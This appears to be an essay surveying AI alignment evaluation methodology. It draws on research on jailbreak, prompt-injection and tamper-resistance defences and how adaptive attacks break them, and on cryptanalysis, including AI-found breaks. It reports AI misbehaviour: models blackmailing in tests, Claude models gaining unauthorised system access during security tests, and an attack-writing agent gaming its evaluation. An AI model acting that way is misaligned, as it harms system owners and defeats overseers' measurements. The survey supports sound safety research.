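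This is good evidence that a model can pass a test by learning something narrower than its developers intended, and that better training data can help. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of this material was about blackmail.

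Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show even more directly that training examples alone don't determine what a model learns. They trained two models on documents describing different sets of values, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. A breaker can point out that the same examples led to two outcomes, though a builder can answer that the researchers used the documents to choose which outcome they got.

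Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a network's internals, to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. This suggests developers can't yet reliably predict these effects from the training data alone. Lindsey also describes a growing concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people learn less from reading the reasoning it does write.

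Failures have also occurred outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier reports on its models but hadn't eliminated them.

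In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, and improved the results for all ten without making the models less capable. This is useful, but given the findings in *Teaching Claude Why*, a better score on a benchmark that training targeted is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

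### Why success doesn't settle the worst case

Researchers need to know the right answers to score any of these methods. They can withhold the answers from the probe, as Mallen and colleagues did, but they can't run the experiment on questions that nobody can check, which are the questions the worst-case argument is about.

The breaker also expects honest reporters in small models. The complexity penalty, for instance, fails only when the predictor is very large. In the quirky models, a simple linear probe could read off the truth, so translation was easy and both sides would have predicted success. Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models, which is the opposite of what the breaker fears, but their largest model had 12 billion parameters and the trend could reverse in larger ones.

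Many alignment researchers accept that methods that work on current models may fail on later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a memo for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. According to *Returning to ARC*, even optimists about monitoring and better training incentives typically expect these methods to break down once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the methods may well all fail at around the same time.

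A success on a small model leaves the worst case open because the conditions are the most favourable to the builder. A failure under those conditions is more informative because it is hard to dismiss as far-fetched. If a probe learns Alice's opinion even when the truth is easy to find, the breaker no longer has to imagine an enormous predictor to make the counterexample plausible. The failure still counts only against the method that failed, and other probes did better on similar models.

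An experiment could get closer to the disputed case by deliberately making translation harder. Researchers could train a series of models on a world they fully understand, such as the Game of Life, with objects made of more and more cells. They could give the reporter labels from a simulated observer who sees only coarse counts. Because they would know the true answers, they could watch for the object size at which the reporter starts giving the observer's answers instead.

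## Attacks on published machine-learning defences

Researchers who protect machine-learning systems from attackers usually know the right output, so they can measure whether a defence fails. The longest record of such failures concerns adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier mislabels them. A defence here is a way of building or training a classifier to label such images correctly. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

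### What a defence claims

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a testable claim, that a classifier is 90% accurate when the attacker has full access to the network but can change each value in the image by at most 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. These conditions are the threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change and what they know. An attack refutes the claim only if it stays within the threat model. An attacker who could replace the whole image would fool any classifier, so their success would reveal nothing about this one.

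Let *c*(*x*) be the label the classifier gives to image *x*, *y* the true label, and *ε* the largest change allowed. The claim is about the classifier's robust accuracy:

*A* = P(*c*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*).

Nobody can try every *δ*, so researchers run attacks that search for a harmful one. The accuracy they measure under any one attack is an upper limit on *A*. Suppose a weak attack finds harmful changes for 20% of images and a better one finds them for 95%. Researchers who use only the weak attack will report 80% accuracy, although *A* is at most 5%.

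A convincing evaluation therefore needs an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Real attackers can do the same. Because they are searching for failures, the worst-case standard is easier to justify here than for training a reporter.

### Two rounds of attacks on image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier, and none came with a proof. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness. This stopped the standard attacks, but images could still be changed in ways that fooled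 the classifier. Attacks designed for these defences found such changes, defeating six of the seven completely and one partly.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Encode each pixel as a string of bits | 50% | 0% |
| Transform the image, for example by compressing it | over 60% | 0% |
| Resize and pad the image at random | 33% | 0% |
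| Clean the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

The rows involve different images and different limits on how much they could be changed, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The inventors of random resizing had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as computationally impossible. The claim made for cascade adversarial training, one of the two defences without the flaw, was true, but it was only that the classifier would be correct about one time in six under attack.

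Hardly any defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether the defences had also become robust. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reported results for all of them. Every defence did worse than its inventors had claimed, and most were no more robust than an ordinary classifier. Breaking them took no new techniques. Inventors had often reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to all the inventors, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

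### Defences for language models

Attackers try to misuse language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent working for someone else follows them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They adapted several kinds of automated search to the defences and held a competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

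| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

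A fixed list of known attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time. Automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the defence and 95% of the time when it did. But a defence that withstands automated search may still be weak. On a selection of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

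Some newer designs have done better. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated test of defences against prompt injection. Five defences had kept the success rate of a fixed set of attacks close to zero, but adaptive attacks got past all of them except Progent, which restricts what the agent can do. A design like this can limit the damage even when the attacker fools the model.

### Retests of unlearning and tamper resistance

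Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so developers have looked for ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge or keep refusing harmful requests after retraining. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried eleven attacks on eight unlearning methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and after unlearning it scored between 24% and 32%, about the same as guessing. Attacks that altered the model brought the scores of seven of the eight versions back to between 57% and 71%, and sixteen steps of further training could be enough.

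The eighth version reached only 36%. It used TAR, a method that *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2025) had presented as able to withstand hundreds of steps of retraining. In the retest, however, TAR damaged the model so badly that its conversation score fell from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2. The attacks may have recovered little because the model could no longer do much. The original paper had limited its claim, calling TAR the first method robust under the paper's own tests.

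In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used case studies to show how easily such tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. They advise researchers to make narrower claims about well-defined threat models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rebuilt seven defences on three models and tuned each attack separately. None of the seven withstood attacks at full strength while leaving the model useful. They also cite a review which found that papers often report defences resisting thousands or tens of thousands of steps of retraining, while the best result in independent tests is several hundred.

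An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and a similar defence, SEAM, against simpler attacks that neither was designed to stop. On one benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 73% against SEAM and from 5% to 26% against TAR. The defences had blocked one way of getting at knowledge that the model still had. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that a study by Łucki and colleagues reached the same conclusion, that unlearning mostly hides knowledge instead of removing it.

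### AI systems that break defences

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defence. AI agents can now do some of this work. In the AutoAdvExBench benchmark, an agent receives a paper describing an image defence, along with the code, and must produce images that fool the classifier. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. In the first version of the study, the best agent broke 21% of the published defences. In the final version, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, while all the agents combined broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the course exercises. These models date from mid-2025, so current ones can probably break more.

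In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new attack programs after studying more than thirty existing ones. Their best program succeeded 80% of the time against an OpenAI model that screens text for harmful content, compared with 48% for the best existing program. Another, developed on unrelated models, succeeded every time against a large version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier program after tuning. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known methods. When one agent ran out of real improvements, it began to game the evaluation, for example by exceeding the limit on the attack's length. This raised its score in development but not on new test cases.

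*Claudini* recommends attacks by AI agents as the minimum test for any new defence. Agents suit this work because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded without relying on the agent's opinion.

### What survived

Adversarial training was the strongest of the nine defences from 2018. Ordinary training chooses the network's parameters *θ* to minimise its average error *ℓ* on a set of images. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst version of each image that an attack can find:

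min*_θ* E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *ℓ*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

In adversarial training, the network faces a new attack at every step, and the attack adapts as the network changes. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network trained this way to 47%, which was consistent with what the method's inventors had claimed. An ordinary network was 95% accurate on unaltered images but had essentially no protection against attack. Adversarial training therefore helps a lot, though the network still fails on about half the attacked images. The method also gives only limited protection against kinds of change that training didn't include, and in 2018 it was hard to use on large image collections.

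MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers resemble adversarial training because they also train on attacks, but they use examples collected beforehand. According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training works only if the search for attacks happens inside the training loop, because a fixed set of examples doesn't prepare a model for attacks nobody has tried yet.

Certified robustness offers a proof instead of a record of failed attacks. For a given image *x*, the proof guarantees that

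*c*(*x* + *δ*) = *c*(*x*) for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

This guarantee means that no change of size *ε* or less can alter the label, whatever method the attacker uses. One simple way to get it is to limit how fast the classifier's scores can change. Suppose that moving the image by a distance *d* changes each label's score by at most *Kd*, and that the top label leads the next by *m*. The lead can then shrink by at most 2*Kd*, so the label can't change while *d* is less than *m*/(2*K*). With scores of 5 and 3 and *K* = 4, the label is safe against any change smaller than 0.25.

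Athalye and colleagues left two defences with proofs out of their study. If such a proof is right and the code matches it, no attack within the threat model can succeed. But the guarantee covers only changes up to *ε*, and the label it protects may already be wrong. It also needs a precise definition of a small change. Nasr and colleagues point out that the work on images had clean definitions, unlike the work on language models. One added word can reverse what a text means, which is also a problem for the continuity proposals for ELK.

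The most reliable unlearning method is to train the model without the unwanted material. *RUB* (2025) tested unlearning in image models and found that retraining without the unwanted data held up under attack, while other methods became much less reliable. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, likewise describes leaving dangerous data out of training as the biggest advance in tamper resistance. An attacker can't recover knowledge the model never learned, though they might still supply it themselves.

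### Whether the defences got better

The repeated breaks clearly improved how image defences are tested, but there is less evidence that they improved the defences themselves. All thirteen defences failed in 2020 even though nearly all had faced adaptive attacks, and many that added something to adversarial training were weaker than adversarial training alone. The thirteen weren't a random sample, so their failure doesn't mean every defence of the period was bad.

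Better standards for testing defences didn't always last. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs that a defence merely hides its gradient, and noted that these might not catch every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defences with fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how defences for image classifiers were tested a decade earlier.

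Some defences show signs of progress. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that adding its technique to an earlier method reduces how much an attacker can recover, even when both versions seem to have forgotten equally well before the attack. Progent's result in *AutoDojo* also suggests progress. Neither defence has yet faced years of attacks by other people, as adversarial training has.

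### Measured breaks and breaks on paper

An attack with measured results is hard to dismiss as far-fetched, because others can run it. A defender can still object that the threat model is too generous to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that one of the defences they broke might be stronger if the attacker didn't know exactly how it altered the image.

But breaking a defence in an experiment rules out much less than a good counterexample on paper. An attack defeats one implementation with one group of settings, while the large predictor in the SmartVault defeats almost every version of the complexity penalty, whatever its settings. Carlini and colleagues warn that even a success on their benchmark isn't a definitive break, because they may have used poor settings or a simplified version of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues likewise don't claim that the ideas behind the thirteen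 defences are worthless. The hidden gradients identified in 2018 are the closest example of a flaw that rules out a family of defences, but the failure of the checklist shows that nobody could say exactly which defences belonged to that family.

Tuning can also repair a broken defence, at least partly. Hossain and colleagues adjusted the settings of a defence called Booster and reduced a model's harmfulness score after a weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned version still scored at least 0.82. Kuo and colleagues added their own attack to the training of the defences they had broken, which reduced the attack's success by 10–20%. Each repair produces a new defence that needs a new adaptive attack, so researchers can keep breaking versions of an idea for years without ruling it out.

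## Breaking ciphers as a model of progress

Cryptographers have spent about fifty years breaking one another's designs, and some of their ciphers have withstood decades of public attack. The inventors of machine-learning defences have had less success. If breaking proposals can lead to good ones, the history of cryptography should show how.

### A hard problem in disguise

In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key encryption schemes. In such a scheme, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of a matching secret key can read it. Their scheme relied on the knapsack problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every list. But the problem is easy if each number is larger than the sum of the numbers before it, because one can start with the largest and work down,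 taking each number that fits in what remains of the total.

Suppose the owner starts with the easy list 2, 3, 7, 15. To disguise it, they multiply each number by 17 and keep the remainder after dividing by 31, which gives the public list 3, 20, 26, 7. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, someone adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and sends the total, 36. The owner multiplies 36 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 31, which is 24. The only numbers in the easy list that add up to 24 are the first, third and fourth, so the owner recovers the bits 1, 0, 1, 1. Real keys used much longer lists of larger numbers.

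Adi Shamir found a fast attack in 1982. Multiplying a public number by 11 gives a multiple of 31 plus one of the small secret numbers, as in 11 × 20 = 7 × 31 + 3. So 11/31 is slightly larger than 7/20, and also slightly larger than 9/26 and 1/3. An attacker who knows neither 11 nor 31 can look for a place where fractions with the denominators 20, 26 and 3 lie close together. Such places are rare in a full-sized key, and the attacker can use a suitable fraction near one of them to turn the public list back into an easy one.

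The general knapsack problem is still as hard as before, because Shamir attacked only the disguise. Cryptographers went on to break nearly all the other knapsack schemes, often with methods for finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. They learned that a cipher based on a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be weak if the keys people generate give easy instances. In 1996, Miklós Ajtai proved that anyone who could solve random instances of one lattice problem could solve *every* instance of another. Designers could then build ciphers on lattices, which had previously been used to break them.

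### Designing against a known attack

Around 1990, Eli Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Many ciphers mix in the key *k* by flipping certain bits of the message, an operation written ⊕. Flipping the same bits in two messages *a* and *b* leaves the difference between them unchanged:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

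The attacker can therefore follow the difference through this step without knowing the key. Other steps change the difference in ways that depend on the data, but some changes are more likely than others. With enough pairs, the attacker can use this bias to recover part of the key.

Once the attack was public, designers could calculate how well a new cipher would resist it. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen did this for their cipher, Rijndael, which repeats the same steps in a series of rounds. Each round passes the data through small substitution tables, and any particular change to a difference happens in a table with a probability of at most 2⁻⁶. The rest of the round spreads differences so widely that any four rounds involve at least 25 tables. If the tables behave independently, a particular path through four rounds has a probability of at most

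(2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰.

There are only 2¹²⁸ possible blocks of data, so an attacker can't collect enough pairs to exploit such a path.

Rijndael won a competition held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST accepted fifteen candidates in 1998 and invited everyone to attack them. Cryptographers found an attack on one, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and selected Rijndael in 2000. Attacks had narrowed the field, but nobody had broken any of the finalists, so NIST couldn't choose the winner by attacks alone and also considered factors such as speed.

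### The post-quantum competition

A large quantum computer would break the public-key schemes that most of the internet uses, so in 2016 NIST asked for replacements. Researchers broke two prominent candidates in 2022, after years of review.

Rainbow was a digital signature scheme, which lets people verify who wrote a message. Its public key was a system of quadratic equations that only the signer, who knew its hidden structure, could solve. Rainbow's designers had added a second layer of this structure to make an older scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), more efficient. Ward Beullens showed that the extra layer gives an attacker linear equations that narrow the search for the secret. His attack could recover a key at the lowest security level in a weekend on a laptop.

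In SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on a key, the secret was a path between two elliptic curves. Each party had to publish where the path sent certain points so that the other could complete the exchange. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found that an attacker could use these points to test guesses about the path one step at a time. The attack took an hour on a laptop (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

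Both attacks exploited something the designers had added, and neither broke the older problems on which the schemes were based. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists the candidates in a later contest for more signature schemes, including UOV and three of its relatives. It also lists SQIsign, which relies on paths between curves but doesn't publish the extra points. SQIsign's designers have used the mathematics of the SIKE attack to make their scheme faster.

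NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices. NIST later chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a second scheme for agreeing on keys. Its *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* describes this as the end of the phase that began in 2016. The contest for additional signature schemes continues. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024) list 14 candidates in *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*. NIST cut these to nine in May 2026, as announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*. By October, the designers of HAWK had withdrawn it, leaving eight.

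### What AI systems broke in 2026

HAWK's designers started with a highly structured lattice and hid it with a transformation. The scheme's security depended on how hard it is to recognise that two lattices have the same shape. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether this was possible. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a usable symmetry. The whole attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

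The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack but no longer meet their security targets. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) puts HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits of security, short of the 128 its designers aimed for.

Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. The team had pushed for efficiency and gone "one step too far". Ducas thinks the break counts against this design, not the underlying mathematics. A person reached similar results later the same week, and according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK with a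 different mathematical approach.

Mythos also found an attack on a version of AES with seven rounds instead of ten. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, so it is no threat to AES. Aumasson suggests that Mythos's failure to find a stronger attack may be more significant. A cipher's long record of surviving attacks can discourage further attempts to break it. Mythos hardly tried at first, writing that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to continue.

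On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. One describes a quantum attack on the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a review group of cryptographers estimated the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, even at the standards' lowest security levels. The other three papers support the security of such schemes.

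Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. But they had always been there, in schemes that were used every day and believed to be sound. Users can move to replacements because cryptographers had spent years preparing schemes based on different mathematics. The review group likewise recommends combining schemes with different foundations, so that a single break doesn't remove all protection.

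### Obfuscation after years of broken candidates

Program obfuscation is a closer parallel, because its early candidates kept failing and no alignment proposal has survived the worst-case standard. Obfuscation means scrambling a program so that it still runs but nobody can work out its secrets. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that the strongest version is impossible, because some programs reveal their secrets no matter how they are scrambled. They proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which the ELK judges later used to hide a human simulator.

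Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate obfuscator in 2013. It needed a multilinear map, a tool that lets anyone multiply many hidden numbers and test whether the result is zero. Attackers found that every successful test also revealed an equation involving the secrets, and that with enough equations they could solve for the secrets. For several years designers patched the maps and the obfuscators, and attackers broke many of the patches.

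Meanwhile, other researchers proved that obfuscation needs much less than this. Cryptographers already had bilinear maps, which multiply only two hidden numbers and had held up well against attack. By 2017, researchers had shown that products of three hidden numbers were enough if someone could find a random-number generator with a very simple formula. Using products of only two required an even simpler generator, and attackers broke the obvious candidates because their outputs revealed too much.

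In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai solved this by giving the generator a public input as well as a secret one. A bilinear map can evaluate the formula as long as it never multiplies more than two secret numbers together, even if it uses the public input in more complicated ways. They proved that anyone who breaks their obfuscation must also break at least one of four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons.

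Researchers learned from the breaks to distrust multilinear maps and found out which generators were too simple. Sahai helped write the 2001 paper, design the 2013 candidate and develop some of the attacks. The breaks alone might have led only to more patches, but the proofs that a smaller ingredient would suffice gave designers something easier to build and attackers something more specific to break. The resulting construction is still far too slow for practical use, and a quantum computer would break it because it relies on bilinear maps.

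Alignment researchers have few proofs of this kind. Christiano and colleagues can say which facts about the predictor would defeat a reporter, but nobody has shown that some modest, well-defined ingredient would be enough to build an honest reporter.

### Why the breaks added up

Cryptographers usually agree on what a break is. In a definition that goes back to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in 1982, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one, and guesses which it was. If *p* is the probability of a correct guess, the scheme is secure when

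|*p* − 1/2|

is negligible for every efficient attacker. Christiano points out in *My research methodology* that cryptographers began with informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually reached definitions like this. Alignment is still at the story stage. Christiano thinks this may be partly because so few people work this way, so it isn't clear that alignment is taking unusually long.

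Anyone can check a good cryptographic attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so its discoverers can send people the code. The attack on seven-round AES takes too much computation to run, and two researchers at Anthropic spent nearly a month becoming confident in it. Most counterexamples to alignment proposals are public, but nobody can run them either, and there is no agreed calculation to check instead.

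Cryptography itself has become less open. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, which is sensible while people still use the affected schemes. Meanwhile, outside designers can't learn from the weaknesses or look for similar ones in their own work. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but not slower research, and argues that confidence should come from surviving rigorous scrutiny rather than from an absence of attacks.

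Many schemes also depend on the same hard problem. For each scheme, a designer proves a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attack into a solution to the problem. Every failed attempt to solve the problem then adds some confidence in all the schemes that depend on it, but a solution could break them all. Green observes that public-key cryptography relies on only a handful of problems, and that too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain they are hard. Many of the ELK counterexamples also share an assumption, that simulating a human is easy, but refuting it wouldn't show that any proposal works.

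Designers can often repair a weakened scheme by making it bigger. Each extra bit in an ideal cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key and adds very little work for the user. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore its security, but HAWK would lose the efficiency that was its main attraction. Designers also build in a security margin in advance. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, gives this over-engineering as his reason for being more optimistic than Green about what AI attackers will achieve.

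Alignment has no known equivalent of a longer key. With the complexity penalty, making the predictor bigger helps the breaker. The computation-time penalty comes closer, because harder training questions would act somewhat like one if people could supply enough of them.

Finally, cryptographers can attack both real ciphers and weakened versions of them. Mythos can recover the key of a 13-round version of the cipher LEA in under an hour. The full cipher has 24 rounds, and extra rounds generally make a cipher harder to attack, so an attack that stops at 13 gives designers some idea of the remaining margin and is mildly reassuring about the full version. Small models give alignment researchers much less reassurance, because the breaker expects honesty to get harder as models grow.

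### Wei Dai and Christiano on security proofs

In the comments on *My research methodology*, Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used library of cryptographic software, asked why the analogy with cryptography didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic about alignment, as it had made Dai. Dai's reason was that security proofs have often failed to protect real systems. Dai also asked whether Christiano would want similar proofs for alignment before letting an AI become superintelligent, and what would happen if nobody could be confident in the proofs' definitions and assumptions.

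Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe the attacks a proof leaves out. He strongly expected that people had described such attacks on the systems Dai had in mind before anyone built those systems, at least if theorists had examined them formally. In his view, the attacks succeeded mostly because people hadn't made security a priority. He thought that someone like himself, with a background in theory but no expertise in security, could fairly quickly find gaps in almost any practical system with a supposed proof.

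Christiano proposed a test using SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Someone could compare a published security proof with a modern implementation and see whether the proof had a material weakness, and if so, whether people already knew about it or how much effort it took to find. He guessed that people already knew of one. He admitted he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where careful analyses had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

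A proof can fail to protect a system because it leaves out something an attacker can do, or because one of its assumptions is false. Christiano's reply deals with the first problem. The recent breaks mostly illustrate the second and only partly support him. With HAWK, theorists had described the kind of symmetry that would allow an attack, but they couldn't tell whether anyone could find it. An alignment researcher could likewise list the right danger and still misjudge whether it is real.

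Christiano also doubted how far the analogy goes, because a cipher has to withstand attackers who already exist, whereas much of alignment consists of not creating an attacker. Before using an alignment method where failure would be catastrophic, he would still want researchers to prove whatever they can and test the method on hostile inputs. He would also make the training worse in ways that his safety argument allows, to see whether the method still works.

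## Elimination as a form of inference

Finding counterexamples to one alignment proposal after another resembles the old method of listing the possible answers to a question and ruling them out until one is left, which philosophers call eliminative induction. The method depends on having a nearly complete list. Philosophers also developed it to find out what is true, whereas alignment researchers are trying to build something that works.

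### From Bacon to strong inference

Francis Bacon described the method in *The New Organon* in 1620. He distrusted generalising from favourable cases and thought people could reach a positive conclusion only after ruling out enough alternatives. One of his tests was about the cause of weight. If bodies are heavy because the earth attracts them, and the attraction weakens with distance, a pendulum clock should run slower than a spring clock at the top of a tall steeple. If weight is part of a body's own nature, the two clocks should still keep the same time.

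John Stuart Mill set out rules for elimination in 1843. Under his method of difference, if two cases differ in only one respect and an effect occurs in just one of them, that difference is at least part of the cause. A few years later, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis compared two maternity wards in Vienna, one of which had far more deaths from childbed fever. He ruled out overcrowding, because the safer ward was more crowded, and several other explanations. The philosopher Alexander Bird, in a 2010 paper listed on PhilArchive, treats this as a good example of finding a cause by elimination. But Semmelweis's initial list of explanations didn't include the correct one, that doctors were carrying matter from corpses on their hands. It occurred to him after a colleague was wounded by a student's knife during an autopsy and died of a similar illness.

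The best-known modern version comes from the biophysicist John Platt. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, asked scientists to apply these steps to every problem, explicitly and regularly:

1. Devise several alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them.
3. Carry it out so as to get a clean result.
4. Repeat the procedure with finer versions of the hypotheses that remain.

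One of Platt's examples is benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. If its bonds alternate between single and double, there should be five ways to replace two of its hydrogen atoms with other groups. Chemists found three, the number expected if all the bonds are alike.

Platt thought molecular biology and particle physics had advanced so quickly because people in those fields worked like this every day. He quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who told biologists in 1958 that if they stopped experimenting for a while and thought about how cells could make proteins, they would find about five possible ways, not fifty. Fudge explains in *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* that the method works only if the answer is one of a handful of reasonable explanations. Nobody has a similar argument that there are only a few possible alignment methods.

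O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, object that Platt never showed that successful sciences use strong inference more than others do. They also say that more careful histories of some of his examples don't support his account, and that he left out important advances that scientists made in other ways. Success stories alone can't show that the method works, because unsuccessful scientists may use it just as often. Citing program obfuscation as evidence that years of breaking proposals lead to a good one has the same problem, unless one also counts the fields where no proposal survived.

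Platt also claimed that no method is faster than strong inference. *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?* (McDonald, 1992) reviews an experiment in which people who set up strong tests were much less likely to find the truth than people who ran simple tests of a single false hypothesis. One such experiment is weak evidence about molecular biology, but it is more direct evidence than Platt offered.

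### What happens to the probability of a refuted method

Evidence rarely contradicts a hypothesis outright, so modern accounts use probabilities. For two rival hypotheses *hᵢ* and *hⱼ* and evidence *e*, Bayes' theorem gives

P(*hᵢ* | *e*) / P(*hⱼ* | *e*) = [P(*e* | *hᵢ*) / P(*e* | *hⱼ*)] × [P(*hᵢ*) / P(*hⱼ*)].

If *e* is impossible under *hᵢ*, observing *e* reduces the probability of *hᵢ* to zero. If the other hypotheses all predict *e* equally well, the ratios between their probabilities don't change, so each gains probability in proportion to what it already had. If the refuted hypotheses had a total probability of *R*, the probability of each remaining one rises from P(*h*) to P(*h*)/(1 − *R*). The philosopher James Hawthorne, quoted in McCoy's *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning* (2021), considers this refutation of false competitors the essence of Bayesian reasoning.

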